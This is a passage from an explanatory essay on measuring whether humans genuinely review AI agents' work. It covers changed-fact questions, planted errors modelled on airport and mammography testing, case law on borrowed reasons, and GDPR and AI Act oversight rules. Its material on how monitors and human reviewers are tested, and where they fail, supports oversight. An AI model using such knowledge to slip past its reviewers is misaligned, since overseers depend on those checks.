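| Girder 3 has lost 6% of its capacity | Approve, since the rating is still 1.05 | She doesn't know how much margin there is |
| Girder 3 has lost 6% and the truck weighs 2,200 kN | Refuse, since the rating is 0.95 | She remembers the page's limits but not how they combine |
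| The police can't close the other lane | Refuse | She missed the assumption on which the result depends |
| The haulier has a different name | Approve | She is guessing, or relying on something irrelevant |

The second question is the most revealing. According to the page, she should refuse if girder 3 has lost over 9% of its capacity or if the load exceeds 2,290 kN. Neither has happened, so an engineer who had only memorised the limits would approve. To get it right, she has to see that both changes use up the same margin:

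rating = (0.94 × 3,900 − 1,125) / (1.1 × 2,420) = 2,541 / 2,662 = 0.95

Lumbroso's record on logins to a mobile app raises a similar question. The choice would reverse if a website replaced the app, but the record has no rule for what happens if the team adds a website and keeps the app. Lumbroso asks about that case, and the reader has to extend the record's reasoning to answer.

Someone who guesses between "approve" and "refuse" will get all four questions right one time in 16, so the colleague should also ask for the reason behind each answer. The test takes perhaps ten minutes, so it is practical for a sample of permits. But it covers only the facts that the colleague thinks to change, and he may have overlooked the foundations too.

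### Planted errors in airport screening

A seeded error is a known mistake planted in the work to see whether the reviewer catches it. Unlike an interview after signing, it tests what the reviewer does during an ordinary review. Pistillo and colleagues propose using it to measure whether people at AI companies judge their agents' proposals or rubber-stamp them. They point out that US clinical laboratories must already process samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside real patients' samples. AI companies have tested their automated monitors with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

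The best-known system, threat image projection, is used in airports. It adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener should stop the bag, and then learns that the threat was fictional. Screeners who detect less than a target percentage of these images in a month must take remedial training, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office.

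Planted threats may also help people find real ones. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and real bombs are extremely rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for the letters T and O among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding trials with planted letters raised the share of the other targets students found from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, all the planted letters were one kind, and students got no better at finding the other kind. Planted letters seem to help because students come to expect the letters they have been shown, so a department that plants only wrong sums shouldn't expect its engineers to get better at noticing a missing lane closure.

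The evidence for airports is less direct, because a student looking for letters has an easier job than a screener. Screeners can also learn to recognise the test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of projected threats. But when 51 screeners there rated a sample of 600 images, they judged about a third to be visibly artificial or to show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may therefore have caught some of the projected threats by recognising them as fakes.

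A high score on one test may not carry over to another. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered searches and equipment as well as X-ray images, so they don't contradict the projection scores, but an airport that looked only at those scores would have missed the problem. Who runs the test also matters. When an outside contractor repeated covert tests at 40 US airports, screeners did worse than they had with local testers. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and some airports had struggled to find role players the screeners wouldn't recognise. GAO also found that in one year nearly 14% of airports reported no projection results.

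### What a catch rate of 14 out of 20 means

Suppose the department plants 20 errors in one engineer's work over a year and she catches 14, or 70%. With so few errors, her true rate could be quite different. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.7, n = 20 and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the result is 0.668 ± 0.187, or about 48% to 85%, so she may be missing anywhere from one in seven errors to half of them. The department can't conclude that she is worse than a colleague who caught 17, or that she has improved since last year, when she caught 12.

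If an engineer caught 70 of 100 planted errors, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 78%. But if one permit in 20 contains a planted error and each permit takes four hours to review, an engineer would need 1,600 hours, most of a working year, to encounter even 20 errors. The department could reach 100 errors sooner by pooling the results of five engineers, but it would then be measuring the office's catch rate rather than any one engineer's.

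The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors got through. If she found seven real errors during the same year and catches 70%, there were probably about ten, so about three reached the road. The ends of the interval give a range of one to eight. The estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, and the department can make this more likely by copying mistakes its agent has made.

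An engineer who refused every permit would catch every planted error, so the department must also count false alarms. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out four outcomes of a screening decision, depending on whether there is a threat and whether the screener reports one. For permits, the department can include applications it already knows are sound and count how many the engineer refuses.

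### Planting errors without causing harm

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, show how to do this in live work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers and recommended further tests for 20% of the healthy cases. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers.

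The gap between the two settings is a reason not to rely on a test day, although they differed in more than the number of cancers. An engineer who knows that a batch of ten records is a test will probably catch more problems than she does on an ordinary workday.

The mammograms carried invented names and identity numbers, and the researchers blocked them from producing an official report. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal result saw a message saying that the case was a test. All the radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case. The planted cases raised the share of patients with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%.

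A permit office should likewise invent an application rather than put an error into a real one. If the engineer missed an error in a real application, the department would have to be certain it could stop the permit before the truck moved. Even if it stopped the permit, the false figure might stay in the files, where an agent could use it for the next one. The department should also end the test before the engineer applies her seal, to avoid leaving a sealed analysis of a bridge that doesn't exist.

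Planted errors can make ordinary review worse. An engineer who finds that girder 3 is badly corroded might assume the corrosion is a test and report it less urgently. To prevent this, the department should have her treat every error as real until someone tells her otherwise. It should also avoid punishing individuals for low scores, because the scores are so imprecise and because a frightened engineer can protect herself by refusing sound permits.

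### How courts judge borrowed reasons

Courts have had to decide whether a judge or official thought about a decision that somebody else largely wrote. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital*, the trial judge awarded about $4 million to the family of a boy who had suffered brain damage at birth. The judge had copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the family's written arguments. The appeal court ordered a new trial.

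The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed in 2013. It discouraged such copying but held that copying alone doesn't show a failure to decide independently. The defendants had to show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge hadn't put his mind to the issues. They couldn't, because he had rejected some of the family's arguments and written some of the analysis himself. The Court then examined the findings and upheld only the finding that a doctor had failed to obtain the mother's informed consent, throwing out the negligence findings against other staff.

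A judge can therefore show enough independence to satisfy a court and still adopt bad reasons. This judge's departures from the family's arguments were evidence that he had considered those points, but not that he had tested the paragraphs he copied. Similarly, when an engineer changes only the speed limit on the agent's permit, the change shows some judgment about speed but doesn't show that the engineer assessed the steel.

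The American rule comes from *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had issued an order setting maximum fees for livestock traders in Kansas City, and the traders alleged that he had acted without hearing or reading any of the evidence. The Supreme Court ruled that if this was true, the order was invalid, because "the one who decides must hear". He didn't have to attend the hearing, and subordinates could collect, sift and analyse the evidence, as long as he considered it himself before deciding.

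When the case went back, the Secretary testified that he had dipped into the huge record to get its drift, read the written arguments and talked to his officials. The Supreme Court struck down the order in 1938 because the traders had never had a proper chance to answer the government's case. It declined to examine how he had reached his conclusions, and in 1941 it added that nobody should have questioned him about it. US courts now ask officials such questions only in unusual cases, such as when there is strong evidence of bad faith.

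A court may have good reason not to question officials, since every losing party would ask it to. An employer doesn't have this problem and can question its signatories the same week. Courts can also insist on written reasons. Lumbroso cites a 1980 case in which New Jersey's Supreme Court reversed a judgment because the judge hadn't explained how he estimated the award. Requiring such an explanation would expose an engineer who recorded only "adequate", but not one who copied a good explanation from the agent.

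### Legal tests of human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation can avoid the rule by having a person decide, so regulators and courts have had to say how much that person must do. Guidelines from European data protection authorities require meaningful involvement, rather than "a token gesture", from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

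The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this to Uber in 2023, after the company shut drivers out of its app for alleged fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. Uber had to produce evidence of the employees' involvement, and describing its procedure wasn't enough.

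Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank used this score to decide whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on the score. By analogy, an agent's ranking of grant applicants might count as the decision if the officer nearly always follows it, even though she signs the list.

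The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules, in force since February 2026, permit many more such decisions if people can learn about them, contest them and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement in detail, though ministers can add to the definition.

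The UK's Information Commissioner's Office gave more specific guidance on AI before the Act. It said reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors and be able to go against the recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. A 97% approval rate could therefore attract the regulator's attention, and results from changed-fact questions or planted errors would be much better evidence of genuine assessment than a log of reading times.

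Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to make it possible for people to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Under a separate article, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

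Article 14 mostly guarantees the opportunity to judge, which is level 1 on the scale of adoption. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate confirmation matters because nurses' double checks were rarely independent.

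### A live trial in theoretical computer science

Theoretical computer scientists now have to find out whether authors understand their own papers. Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI that is good enough for the field's major conferences is becoming more common. The organisers of STOC, one of those conferences, explain in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, they require a video of an author explaining each paper. Authors may use AI, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names.

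A signed statement would be simpler, but the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) found that it couldn't rely on authors' declarations about AI use in its position paper track. It began auditing how authors had produced their submissions because so many appeared to break its rules.

The STOC video is a large-scale explanation test. It has the same weakness as the interview and allows no follow-up questions. An author can read from a script that an AI wrote. The conference could learn more by choosing some papers at random and asking their authors, live, what would happen to the proof if one of its assumptions failed.

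In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) give stronger evidence that they adopted an AI's reasoning. One problem in the paper is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and many researchers had assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. Anthropic's model Claude found an algorithm that does, and the exponent is now 1.9992.

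The two authors then worked to understand the algorithm, simplified and strengthened it, and derived further results from it. Claude also checked the main results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. That check establishes that the results are true, but it isn't evidence that either author understood the proofs.

The authors understand their proof well enough to answer a changed-fact question about it, namely whether a different multiplication method would have worked as well. Their algorithm adapts a 1982 method for multiplying large tables of numbers, skipping the operations that aren't needed for the relevant entries. They explain that this wouldn't work well with most other methods, and that they tried a similar approach with a different one and failed. It works here because the underlying formula has many zeros in useful places. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for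 3SUM and APSP* (2026) has since simplified the argument further, which would have been difficult if the published version had only certified that the result was correct.
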